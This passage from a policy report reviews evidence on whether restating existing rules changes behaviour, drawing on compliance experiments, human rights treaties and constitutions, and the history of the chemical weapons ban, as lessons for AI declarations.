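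Within 50 days, 7.7% of the people the agency sent a letter had registered, compared with 0.8% of those who got no letter. After that, the two groups registered at the same rate. The next table compares the versions of the letter, counting only delivered letters.

| Version of the letter | Newly registered | Confirmed or updated an existing registration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.6% | 29.1% |
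| Standard with a threat of inspection and legal costs | 9.7% | 29.7% |
| Standard with the fact that 94% of households had registered | 8.2% | 27.5% |
| The 94% figure and the threat | 9.7% | 27.8% |
| Standard with an appeal to fairness | 8.2% | 25.9% |
| The appeal and the threat | 9.3% | 28.3% |

The threat raised registrations by about one percentage point, which was statistically significant. The fairness appeal and the 94% figure had no significant effect on registrations, although the figure may have raised them slightly in towns where evasion was common. The appeal also reduced replies from people who were already paying, perhaps because it reminded them that others were cheating. Fellner and colleagues caution that their sample consisted largely of suspected evaders, who may be unusually unresponsive to moral arguments.

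The large gap between receiving a letter and receiving nothing is weaker support for reminders than its size suggests. The standard letter contained no threat in its main text, but it came from an enforcement agency to a named person and pointed out that no registration existed at that address. An enclosed sheet gave the maximum fine. In a follow-up survey, people who saw any of the letters thought detection more likely. In the terms of the earlier model, the letter raised p, the expected chance of punishment, and probably changed q, the belief that the conduct was unlawful, very little. The letter also came with a form and a postpaid envelope, so some people may have registered because it had become easier.

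The agency was meanwhile running about three broadcast advertisements a day explaining the duty to pay. People who received no letter could see these too, but hardly any of them registered. This suggests that a general announcement has little further effect on people who have ignored earlier ones. However, 94% of Austrian households were already paying, and the advertisements may have helped to keep them doing so.

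Reminders have also worked on professionals. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a 2014 randomised trial in which Maruani and colleagues e-mailed the investigators of completed drug studies about their duty to post results. Six months later, results were available for 24% of the studies whose investigators had received the e-mail and for 14% of the others. At a German registry in 2023, researchers completed draft registrations for 11% of studies within five weeks of an e-mail, against 4% without one. Many researchers who miss such a deadline have probably just put off the paperwork, so a reminder is more likely to work on them than on a company that profits from breaking the law.

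### Phone calls to New York landlords

Experiments on discrimination are a closer test of how an AI rule might work, because discrimination is hard to detect and the people responsible usually know that it is illegal. *Can the Government Deter Discrimination?* (Fang, Guess and Humphreys, 2019) reports an experiment run with New York City on 653 landlords and brokers between April 2012 and December 2013. Nearly 85% of them were brokers, who must show that they know fair housing law to get a licence.

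Three testers with matching incomes and backgrounds, one white, one black and one Hispanic, each arranged to view the same flat. About two hours before the first viewing, a city employee phoned some of the landlords. In one version of the call, the employee reminded them of their obligations under fair housing law and gave them the web address of the city's human rights commission. In another, the employee added that discrimination could lead to damages and civil penalties of up to $250,000. A control group received no call.

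Landlords who received no call rang back 21.3% of white testers and 14.9% of Hispanic testers, a gap of 6.4 percentage points. The plain reminder narrowed the gap by an estimated 3.7 points, but the true effect could easily have been zero (p = 0.41). The call that mentioned penalties narrowed it by an estimated 6.6 points, just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056). Neither call detectably reduced discrimination against black testers, and the call about penalties may have made it slightly worse.

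Fang and colleagues say their sample was too small to reliably detect effects of about six points, roughly the size of the whole gap for Hispanic testers, so the results do not prove that reminders fail. The experiment also does not show that naming penalties works better, because the effects of the two calls did not differ significantly. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers could not rule out that neither call had any effect. For a regulator planning to warn employers about discriminatory hiring software, the experiment suggests that even a personal call from an authority with a record of enforcement may change little, and that measuring the change would require a very large trial.

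### Companies and an international rule

The experiments closest to an AI company's position under international law tested firms that set up shell companies, which have no business of their own and can hide who owns money. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants governments to be able to find the real owner of every company, so these firms are supposed to check who their customers are. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman e-mailed such firms around the world, posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They randomly varied whether the e-mail mentioned the international rule.

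*Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013) reports an experiment in which 1,264 firms in 182 countries received e-mails. Firms that read about possible legal penalties were less likely than a comparison group to reply, and less likely to ask for the documents the rule requires. Part of the fall in compliance may come from the missing replies, since a cautious firm that ignores a suspicious e-mail never asks for documents.

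The same researchers then contacted 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States for *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015). *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary of this work, reported that mentioning international law had no significant effect. An offer to pay extra made firms less likely to comply.

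In a later study, *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) sent 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Mentioning the rule again had few effects overall, but firms in tax havens responded markedly. Those firms were also generally more likely to comply than firms in the rich countries of the OECD. The researchers had planned this comparison before collecting their data, so it is less likely to be a chance result found by searching the data. This may be because governments had pressed tax havens over secrecy for years, giving firms there more reason to believe that someone would act on a breach.

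Allred and colleagues also compared firms' behaviour with the Task Force's ratings of national laws. A country's rating explained less than 4% of the variation between firms on the rule about identifying owners, and almost none on two related rules. A government can thus write an international standard into its law without much change in what firms do.

These e-mails all came from a would-be customer who mentioned a rule while asking for a service that might break it, so a firm could reasonably take the mention as a sign that the customer wanted to get around the rule. A letter from a financial supervisor might have had more effect.

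### Public support for an unlawful policy

Telling voters that a policy is illegal might turn them against it and lead their government to change course. Geoffrey Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) found in a survey experiment that information about international legal commitments modestly reduced Americans' support for torture. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) found no significant reduction when they told Americans that torture violates international law or the US Constitution. Because the ban on torture is well settled, these experiments come close to testing pure restatements of existing law, and they suggest that the effect on opinion is small at best.

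In a similar study of military technology, Kreps and Wallace (2016) found that criticizing American drone strikes on legal grounds could lower public support for them. Horowitz (2016) found that Americans' support for autonomous weapons depended heavily on the situation, rising when the weapons would protect American troops and when other countries were developing them. Horowitz varied the military circumstances but not the legal ones, so the study does not measure the effect of a declaration. Still, anyone who tells voters that a weapon is unlawful will have to compete with officials who say it saves soldiers' lives.

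### From individuals to companies and governments

Most people in these experiments risked cents, or at most a few hundred euros a year. A company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable AI feature has far more to lose, and in the shell company studies even the offer of a premium weakened compliance. However, large companies have public reputations, unlike the anonymous participants in the traffic light task.

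Who receives the message may matter more in an organisation than with an individual. The Austrian letter went to someone who could register that day, but a declaration addressed to "developers" may reach a policy team that has no say over the product. Reaching the right employees would not be enough by itself, since researchers who showed software developers a professional code of ethics found no change in their decisions.

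A General Assembly resolution on AI resembles the broadcast advertisements in the Austrian case, which were public and required no reply. A regulator's letter to a named company about a named product, asking for a reply within 14 days, is closer to what the licence agency did. The experiments give more reason to expect results from such letters, though largely because recipients take them as a sign of enforcement.

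It is uncertain how long any effect would last. The Austrian researchers saw no difference in new registrations after 50 days, and the New York team measured behaviour only soon after the calls. Funk's data cover decades, but they concern a long-standing law with a small fine that kept reminding citizens of it.

These experiments are least informative about governments. Laboratory games show how a state might respond if it faced the same payoffs as the players, but a cabinet has to weigh allies, voters and generals, and it can dispute what the law means. Researchers cannot randomly assign treaties or declarations to countries, so they have to rely on the historical record, in which the states that accept a prohibition may already have been more inclined to comply.

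## Human rights declarations: giving courts and campaigners a text to use

Since 1948, governments have repeatedly declared the same acts forbidden in non-binding declarations, in treaties that bind the states that ratify them, and in their own constitutions. Political scientists have debated since the late 1990s whether this reduced abuse.

The optimists among them expect other people to use a declaration, and rarely expect a government to stop just because it has read one. Once diplomats agree on a text, drafters of constitutions copy it or judges cite it when they decide what the law is. Campaigners quote it to journalists and foreign governments, and victims of the forbidden treatment sue. In the earlier model, these people can raise p, the chance of punishment, and R, the loss of standing.

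### From a declaration to a judgment

In 1976 a Paraguayan police chief, Américo Peña-Irala, tortured 17-year-old Joelito Filártiga to death. The boy's father opposed the country's dictator, and the family's efforts in the Paraguayan courts failed. Peña later moved to New York, where the family sued him under a 1789 US statute that lets foreigners sue over violations of "the law of nations". In 1980 a federal appeals court held that customary international law forbids officials to torture citizens of their own country. Its evidence included two declarations that were not legally binding, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the UN General Assembly's 1975 declaration against torture. A judge later awarded the family about $10 million, but the US authorities had already deported Peña and the family never collected it.

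The family needed an independent court and a statute that let them sue there, and they found both abroad. In 2004 the US Supreme Court limited such suits to violations of a few well-settled rules, and in 2013 it ruled out most cases about conduct in other countries. Lawyers could then do much less with the declarations, even though the texts had not changed.

A court willing to enforce general rights may not need a specific text. In 2020 judges in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to flag people as likely welfare cheats. Privacy groups and a trade union federation had sued under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950. The judges found the law behind the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it was fair. A declaration against automatically flagging people as suspects would have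 added little to the plaintiffs' case.

Campaigners in the Soviet Union had a text but no such court. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement that repeated their commitment to human rights, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The next year, the physicist Yuri Orlov and others set up a group in Moscow to document breaches. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and by 1982 arrests had forced the group to dissolve. Western governments raised the prisoners' cases at the conferences that followed up the agreement, so the activists' work exposed their government to criticism abroad. Historians still disagree about how much this contributed to the end of communist rule.

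Statistical evidence also suggests that courts matter. Hicks (2021), in *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties*, a review written for the British government, reports that the political scientists Emilia Powell and Jeffrey Staton found that governments facing effective domestic courts were less likely to ratify the UN Convention against Torture in full and then violate it. The courts may have restrained these governments, or governments that expected to lose in court may have ratified only if they meant to comply.

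### How far the instruments repeated existing law

| Instrument | Binding | Earlier law | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) | No | No general human rights treaty, though many constitutions already had some of the rights | Restatement of much national law; no new legal duty |
| Genocide Convention, Article I (1948) | Yes | A 1946 General Assembly resolution affirming that genocide is an international crime | Restatement in form; clarification for genocide in peacetime |
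| UN declaration against torture (1975) | No | The 1948 declaration, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the European Convention | Restatement of the ban, with a definition added |
| UN Convention against Torture (1984) | Yes | All of the above and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Restatement of the ban; extension in the duties attached to it |

In Article I of the Genocide Convention, states "confirm" that genocide is a crime in peace as well as in war. Whether it was a crime in peacetime had been open to doubt, because the Nuremberg judges had declined to punish persecution that they could not connect to the war. At Adolf Eichmann's trial in 1961, his lawyer objected that Israel was trying him under a law it had passed after his crimes. The Jerusalem court answered, relying partly on the word "confirm", that genocide had already been a crime. A treaty that openly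 created a new offence would have helped the judges less, so a restatement can have a legal advantage over a new ban for past conduct.

The Genocide Convention did much less to prevent genocide. During the killing in Rwanda in 1994, American officials avoided calling it genocide, partly because they worried that the word would oblige them to act.

The Convention against Torture repeated an existing ban, but it also required states to make torture a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory. A researcher who finds that countries changed after ratifying it has therefore measured the combined effect of the restated ban and the new duties.

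### Declared rights in national constitutions

The evidence is strongest for the effect of declarations on constitutions. *Getting to Rights* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons, 2013) records which of 74 rights appear in each of 680 constitutions written between 1789 and 2006. The Universal Declaration contains 35 of those rights, while the constitutions in force in 1948 contained 18 on average. The nine constitutions written in 1947 averaged 17.6 rights, and the six written in 1949 averaged 31.

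Fifteen constitutions are too few to settle the matter, and drafters after the Second World War were adding rights for many reasons. The researchers therefore compared the spread of rights in the declaration with the spread of other rights. After allowing for each right's age and how common it was in 1948, they found that later constitutions were about 53% more likely to include a right if it was in the declaration. No constitution in force in 1948 recognised a right to the benefits of science or to the free development of one's personality, but of the 350 written since, 10% include the first and 22% the second.

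The 53% estimate is probably too high. It accounts for how popular each right was in 1948 but not for how fast it was already spreading. According to the researchers' figures, the rights that entered the declaration were spreading faster than the others before 1948. The drafters had drawn on ideas that were popular at the time, and the newer a country's constitution was, the more closely the declaration resembled it. This objection doesn't apply to the two rights that started from zero, which suggest that a non-binding list can put new ideas into binding law.

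Some rights that the declaration omitted became rarer. Jury trial fell by 53%, the right to petition by 34% and bans on censorship by 31%. Elkins and colleagues think the omission may be partly responsible, though other omitted rights, such as the right to bear arms, were already declining. This evidence is weak, but it is relevant to the worry about a contrario inference, because drafters who copy from a list may drop what it omits without deciding to.

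The researchers also found that countries that had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, wrote constitutions 0.08 closer to it on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about four of the 52 rights in the study. Ratifiers and non-ratifiers had similar constitutions in 1965, which makes it less likely that only countries already in agreement joined. Constitutions written after 1948 and after 1966 were also closer to the covenant, by 0.05 and 0.06, whether or not the country had ratified it. Even so, a substantial group of later constitutions showed no sign of the covenant's influence.

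Elkins and colleagues explain the copying as coordination on a focal point. People writing a constitution after a war or revolution need a list of rights that no faction can dismiss as its opponents' programme, and a text that most of the world has endorsed is a convenient choice. But the text is easy to copy, and a government does not give anything up merely by writing a right into its constitution.

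### Torture bans on paper and in the cells

Drafters were slow to copy the ban on torture into constitutions. Of the 552 constitutions in the data written before 1984, 187 (34%) banned torture explicitly, compared with 137 of the 166 (83%) written afterwards. Most constitutions still lacked a ban after the declarations of 1948 and 1975 and the covenant, so the binding convention of 1984, which requires states to pass laws against torture, may have caused the increase. But many of the later constitutions were written as communist and one-party rule ended around 1990, when drafters were adding rights of all kinds.

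Chilton and Versteeg (2015), in *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, tested whether constitutional bans on torture reduced it. They compared countries with similar constitutional commitments in other areas, using data corrected for known biases in older measures of torture. They found no significant or meaningful reduction with either the corrected or the conventional data. They counted such a ban in about 84% of countries, so having one did little to set a country apart. They accept that the data may be too poor to show a real effect, or that the bans may need more time to work.

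Elkins and colleagues found a more hopeful result for civil liberties in general, using country ratings from the American organisation Freedom House for 1972 to 2006, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ratifying the covenant was associated with a direct gain of 0.053. Writing all the relevant liberties into a constitution, compared with none, was associated with a gain of 0.121. But ratification raised the share of liberties in the constitution by only 0.102, so its indirect effect through the constitution was about 0.012 (0.102 × 0.121), or roughly one point on a 100-point scale.

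Torture may be an especially hard case because it happens out of sight, to people the police have isolated. When a government closes a newspaper, the public can see it, and the newspaper can hire a lawyer. In their 2020 book *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, Chilton and Versteeg argued that rights exercised through organisations, such as unions, religious groups and political parties, have more effect than rights that individuals hold alone. If that carries over to AI, film actors with a union are well placed to use a declaration against voice cloning. Job applicants rejected by a hiring tool would find a declaration harder to use, since many never learn that software scored them.

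### Whether ratified treaties change practice

Linda Camp Keith's 1999 study, which Hicks summarises, compared countries inside and outside the covenant. Members treated their people significantly better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Keith ran further tests.

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 166 countries over nearly forty years. She measured genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the number of women in parliament. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties again had better average records. After she controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected, and no treaty was reliably associated with better ones. The exception was fully democratic countries, where ratification seemed to be associated with improvement.

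Hathaway argues that governments ratify treaties partly to express a position. If outsiders reward the position and nobody checks the practice, ratifying is an easy way to relieve pressure for reform. But later researchers who looked for rewards after countries ratified four major human rights treaties found almost no increase in aid, economic agreements or public praise. This weakens her explanation but doesn't refute it, because it is harder to measure whether ratifying spared countries criticism they would otherwise have faced.

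Selection effects can distort these comparisons. A treaty looks better than it is if the countries that join already had good records, and worse if they had bad ones. Suppose countries scoring 4 out of 10 for human rights join a treaty that raises them to 5, while those scoring 8 stay out. The members still trail by three points, so a careless comparison makes a useful treaty look harmful. Something similar may happen among dictatorships. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) reported that autocratic governments with a record of abuse were more likely to sign and ratify human rights agreements, which then had at best a small effect on what they did. Hathaway herself warned that abusive countries might be keener to ratify.

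In a 2005 article subtitled "The Paradox of Empty Promises", Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui used State Department and Amnesty International reports on repression between 1976 and 1999. Like Hathaway, they found no systematic evidence that ratification improved a country's practices, but they also found that countries whose people had more ties to international campaigning organisations protected rights better. The paradox, they argue, is that governments sign insincerely but by signing help make human rights legitimate, which gives campaigners a way to put pressure on them.

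That result suggests asking where treaties work. Neumayer (2005), in *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?*, found that ratification rarely had the same effect everywhere. Improvement was more likely in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens took part in more international organisations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification brought no improvement and was sometimes followed by more violations.

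The political scientist Beth Simmons, who co-wrote *Getting to Rights*, gave the fullest account of why in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She argued that a treaty is useful in partial or new democracies, where people have both a grievance and some chance of being heard. In a stable autocracy the police crush people who try to use a treaty, and in a stable democracy people already have most of the rights and little reason to campaign for them. In her results for torture, ratification was associated with improvement only in the partial or new democracies. She criticised Hathaway's study for treating ratification as if states had joined at random and for looking for one effect across very different countries. The legal scholar Eric Posner, a sceptic about human rights law, has questioned her methods.

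Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter dispute the claim that treaties fail in the harshest states. In *Contentious Compliance*, they used 25 years of data from more than 140 countries to predict how much each government would repress its people, based on how secure its leader was, how much the leader stood to lose by leaving office, and how strong the courts were. They then estimated the effect of a treaty. Entman (2019) reported in *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* that, once a treaty was in place, repression fell furthest below the predicted level under the governments expected to be most repressive. These governments had secure leaders, weak courts and often mines or oil wells that enriched the ruler. Conrad and Ritter think a treaty changes what everyone expects such a leader to get away with, and they found that people protested more after ratification.

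Conrad and Ritter's finding is hard to square with Neumayer's and Simmons's results. Part of the difference is the baseline, since a government can torture less than predicted and still torture a great deal. The finding may also be a statistical artifact, because cases with the most extreme predictions tend to turn out less extreme anyway. If the finding holds, people can use a text without a strong court, provided they believe it protects them. That belief may be dangerous, as Orlov's case shows.

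### When monitors raise their standards

Nearly all these studies depend on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, which researchers convert into scores. The Political Terror Scale, for example, runs from 1 (good conditions) to 5 (pervasive abuse). Early State Department reports dealt mainly with killings and disappearances. Later ones also cover excessive force and methods of torture that leave no marks, and the department has more local organisations to consult.

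Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, argues that this hides real improvement. Suppose police in one country torture 1,000 people in 1980 and monitors hear of 100 cases. In 2000 the police torture 500 people and monitors hear of 200 cases. Torture has halved, but the country's score has worsened. If the country ratified a treaty in 1990, a researcher relying on the scores will conclude that ratification did harm.

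To correct for this, Fariss estimates a government's true respect for rights, which can't be observed directly, from several sources at once. The model allows scores based on annual reports to become stricter over time, but it keeps the standard constant for records of specific events, such as mass killings, which historians revise as evidence emerges. With the corrected measure, countries that ratified human rights treaties showed more respect for rights than those that did not, which reverses the earlier finding for the torture convention.

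David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the report-based scales, and other critics doubt that conditions have improved much and questioned how Fariss built the model. Fariss replied in *Are Things Really Getting Better?* (2017), an article on how to validate such models. A later experiment found no sign that the people who score reports for the Political Terror Scale had become stricter, which suggests that the bias comes from the reports themselves.

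Fariss's correction removes most of the reason to think that treaties make governments worse, but it does not show that treaties make them better. Chilton and Posner point out that respect for rights, on Fariss's measure, and ratifications of the torture convention both rose over several decades. Two rising trends will correlate even if neither influences the other, so a researcher may mistake a long trend for the effect of a treaty. Even with corrected data, Chilton and Versteeg's study of constitutional torture bans found no effect.

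### A review of 224 studies

In August 2022 the Canadian global health researcher Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of studies on treaties of every kind, under a title calling treaties mostly a failure. They borrowed methods from medicine, where researchers pool many trials of the same drug. One of the team said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that they had searched about 24,000 records and kept 224 studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically.

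Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended, and human rights treaties were among the worst performers. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported that human rights treaties may have done net harm, citing the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which it said probably led to more child labour. That example is doubtful because nearly every state ratified the convention within a few years of its adoption in 1989, leaving hardly any non-members for comparison. Many studies of human rights treaties also have the problems of selection and stricter reporting, and pooling studies does not remove a bias that most of them share.

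Two of the review's findings matter more for declarations than its overall verdict. Enforcement was the only design feature that drafters could change with some prospect of making a treaty work better, which is discouraging for texts without it. The treaties that did work seemed to work through social pressure and shared norms rather than slow legal processes. That supports the theory's claim about reputation more than its claim about courts, although a review of treaties is little guide to how a lawyer might use one sentence in a declaration.

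### Non-binding statements without a treaty

Nobody has measured how much a non-binding declaration alone changes what governments do. With a treaty, researchers can at least compare states that ratified it with states that did not. The General Assembly addresses a declaration to every country on the same day, so there is no comparison group. Elkins and colleagues instead compared declared rights with undeclared ones, but they studied constitutional texts, not government behaviour.

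A court can take up such a text quickly. In July 2022 the General Assembly voted by 161 to 0, with eight abstentions, to recognise a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. Most countries already had some version of it in national law. Three years later the International Court of Justice drew on the resolution in its advisory opinion on climate change and treated the right as essential to other human rights. Neither the resolution nor the opinion is binding, so any effect on emissions will depend on national courts and governments.

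The closest thing to a restatement addressed to one government is a decision by a UN treaty body, a committee of experts that hears complaints from individuals. The committee finds that a state broke a particular rule in a treaty it had already accepted and proposes a remedy, but cannot compel the state to act. OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions* describes more than 1,400 decisions against states from 1979 to 2019, collected by Andreas von Staden and a colleague. States complied with between 19% and 39% of them, depending on how the researchers counted partial compliance. States comply with 50 to 60% of binding judgments in the European system but only 14% of those from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Legal force is therefore not a reliable guide to compliance, though the courts and committees hear different cases against different states.

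States were least likely to carry out the UN committees' orders to pay compensation, though compensation is the remedy they most readily provide under the regional systems. The committees rarely name an amount, so an official who wants to comply does not know what to pay. States with competent, independent civil services complied better, especially where campaigners were free to press them. A declaration on AI that told a ministry to "address" unlawful surveillance would also leave its officials unsure what to do.

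Monitoring may also change which parts of a rule a government follows. The UN Human Rights Council reviews every member state's record in turn and drew lots to set the order, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Governments that came up for review were more likely to release political prisoners and prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to set up truth commissions, which might have uncovered more. AI companies under similar scrutiny might publish a policy or withdraw a notorious feature while giving outside researchers less access to their systems. A drafter who wants more than visible gestures would therefore have to ask for that access in the text.

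## The chemical weapons ban: one rule restated from 1899 to today

Researchers had no comparison group for human rights declarations, but they can compare versions of the poison gas ban over time. Governments stated nearly the same rule in 1899, 1925, 1969, 1989 and 1993, each time adding something different or nothing. Five statements in a century are too few for statistical analysis, and much else changed between them, but we can see which additions came before a change in conduct.

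| Step | What was new | Class | What states did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Named gas projectiles; a general ban on poison already existed | Restatement in narrower words | Both sides used gas in the First World War |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Covered gas however delivered; added germ weapons | Restatement for gas; extension for germs | Italy and Japan used gas; the main powers did not use it on each other in the Second World War |
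| Resolution 2603 A, 1969 | Applied the protocol to tear gas and herbicides | Clarification that some states rejected | The United States renounced most first use in 1975 |
| Paris declaration, 1989 | Nothing in law | Restatement | Iraq used nerve gas again in 1991; treaty talks sped up |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ban on possession, with destruction and inspection | Extension | Members destroyed their declared stocks; Syria broke the ban, and Ukraine accuses Russia of doing so |

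### Gas projectiles and gas cylinders

Poison was already unlawful in war when diplomats met at The Hague in 1899, and the conference repeated the general ban in its regulations on land warfare. In a separate text, the International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, governments agreed to give up projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread such gases. According to a note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, this applied the customary rules on poison and unnecessary suffering to one particular weapon. The declaration therefore restated existing law, but more narrowly, and it lapsed if a state that had not accepted it joined the war. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, saw no sense in forbidding gas while navies were free to drown a ship's crew with a torpedo.

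On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over French and Algerian lines. Defenders of the attack argued a contrario that because the 1899 ban named only projectiles, it allowed gas released from cylinders. The wording was probably more an excuse than a reason, since the German army was short of shells and would have found cylinders convenient anyway.

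British troops released chlorine at Loos five months later. From 1916, French and German guns fired shells that carried gas and little else, which broke the declaration on any reading. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers during the war. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* says the Hague conferences had little effect on warfare in these years, which seems right.

### A promise not to go first

In 1925 the United States proposed a ban on trade in chemical munitions at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. The discussions that followed led to the Geneva Protocol, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (1997). Its drafters wrote the part on gas as a restatement. They recorded that world opinion had "justly condemned" gas and that earlier treaties had forbidden it, then asked states outside those treaties to accept the same ban. They also closed the gap in the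 1899 ban by covering poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The drafters presented only the ban on bacteriological weapons as new.

Many governments attached reservations to the protocol, saying they would not be bound towards states outside it or towards an enemy that used gas first. The protocol also left states free to develop, make and store the weapons, as NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from India's chemical weapons authority, notes. In practice, the parties had promised not to use gas first, while keeping arsenals to retaliate against anyone who did.

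An arrangement like this can restrain even states in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by cheating once. If the payoffs in the earlier table apply to each month of a war, each side gets 1 a month while both hold back. A side that starts using gas gets 2 in the first month and nothing afterwards, because the enemy replies with gas and both then get 0. After three months it has 2, whereas it would have had 3 by holding back. Against an enemy with no gas, however, a side that starts gets 2 every month.

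The next wars fit this logic, since neither victim could retaliate with gas. Italian aircraft spread mustard gas in Ethiopia from 1935, although Italy and Ethiopia had both accepted the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas widely in China from 1937.

### Why the main powers held back in the Second World War

Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all held large stocks of gas, and none used it on the others' armies or cities in any planned way. The German state meanwhile murdered millions of civilians with gas in its camps, so general humanitarian concern cannot explain its restraint on the battlefield. Scholars have offered three main explanations for the restraint.

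Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. In September 1939 Britain and France announced that they would keep the protocol if Germany did, and Germany gave the same assurance. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if an enemy used it first. German chemists had by then developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly told him that the Allies probably had them too. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they warned him that Germany would retaliate.

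But both sides could also retaliate for the bombing of cities, and they bombed cities anyway. The fear of retaliation also explains restraint poorly near the end of a war. By early 1945 Germany had only a few months left to face retaliation, yet it still did not use its nerve agents. Its leaders may have feared punishment after defeat, or lacked the aircraft to deliver them.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships. Governments had tried to limit all three before the Second World War, but only the restraint on gas held. Legro argued that each service followed its own idea of how to fight. The German army, for instance, wanted fast offensives, and officers thought gas would slow them down. His comparison is evidence against crediting the law alone, because states had agreed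 detailed submarine rules in 1930 and 1936 and soon abandoned them. But a service's habits may partly reflect the law, since officers who expect a ban to hold have less reason to train with the weapon or include it in their plans.

Richard Price, another political scientist, gave the fullest account of the ban's own influence in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argued that the ban itself, which dates from before anyone had used modern gas weapons, set gas apart as something a civilised state does not use. He did not think gas was so plainly crueller than burning or blast that its nature could explain the horror it arouses. This stigma means that people condemn the weapon itself, without weighing the harm in each case. A commander who wants to use a stigmatised weapon needs political permission and special reasons, while a colleague can oppose it simply because of what it is. In the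 earlier model, stigma raises R, the loss of standing.

British records from 1940 fit both Price and his critics, since stigma made the decision to use gas harder but did not rule it out. When the head of the army proposed gassing German troops if they landed on British beaches, other officers objected that Britain would lose its moral advantage. Churchill supported the plan anyway, and Britain prepared to carry it out.

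The three explanations may answer different questions. The threat of retaliation best explains where armies used gas, since Ethiopia and China could not respond in kind. Stigma and military habit help to explain why armies kept gas out of a war in which so many other limits collapsed. The protocol's most likely contribution was to give enemies a clear line at which each could expect the other to stop. If so, the assurances of 1939 are a rare case in which repeating a rule may have helped, with little effort, because both sides already wanted to avoid a gas war.

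### Tear gas and herbicides

In the 1960s American forces in Vietnam used large amounts of CS, a tear gas, and sprayed herbicides on forests and crops. The US government maintained that the protocol covered neither. Lawyers disagreed, because the protocol's phrase "poisonous or other gases" could be read either way.

On 16 December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 2603 A that the established rule forbids using any chemical agent in international conflicts for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969) records 80 votes for, 3 against (the United States, Australia and Portugal) and 36 abstentions. The same day, a companion resolution that supported the protocol without addressing this disputed reading passed by 120 votes to none with one abstention, 40 more votes in favour than resolution 2603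 A received.

The assembly's resolution was a clarification by the report's test, but a weak one. American diplomats argued that the assembly had no power to interpret a treaty by majority vote. Britain had long counted tear gas as covered by the treaty, yet two months after the vote it announced that CS, a type of tear gas, was not. The resolution left each government free to follow its own reading, whereas a court ruling would have bound the parties in the case.

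American policy did change in April 1975. President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war except around US bases, and the first use of riot control agents except in defensive situations to save lives, such as rescuing a downed pilot. He did this as national policy, without conceding that the protocol required it. The United States ratified the protocol that year, half a century after signing it.

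The resolution may have caused little of this. The US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists talking points prepared for Henry Kissinger weeks before the vote. One of the three main headings covers ratification, tear gas and herbicides, so the White House was already working on the question. Lord, a White House aide, did call it the "stickiest problem" facing the American ambassador in New York, so the debate embarrassed the government. The army had stopped spraying by 1971, after studies linked one herbicide to birth defects. The decisive pressure for a new policy probably came from the Senate's foreign relations committee, which, unlike the General Assembly, could withhold something the president wanted. It refused to approve the protocol while the administration insisted on its narrow reading.

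### Paris, 1989

Iraqi forces used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 they killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. Both Iraq and Iran had accepted the Geneva Protocol about half a century earlier. UN investigators confirmed several times that gas had been used, but the Security Council imposed no penalty. In the earlier model, the chance of punishment (p) had fallen close to zero.

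President Reagan proposed a conference to reverse the "erosion of respect" for the existing ban. According to an October statement (Reagan Library, 1988), it was meant neither to change the protocol nor to single out any country for past actions. Few diplomatic events have come closer to a pure restatement. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Act of the Paris Conference of States Parties* (1989) lists 149 states that met from 7 to 11 January. A British minister told Parliament that they had adopted a declaration by consensus and that all had pledged not to use chemical weapons (Hansard, 1989). Iraq took part, and the declaration did not name it.

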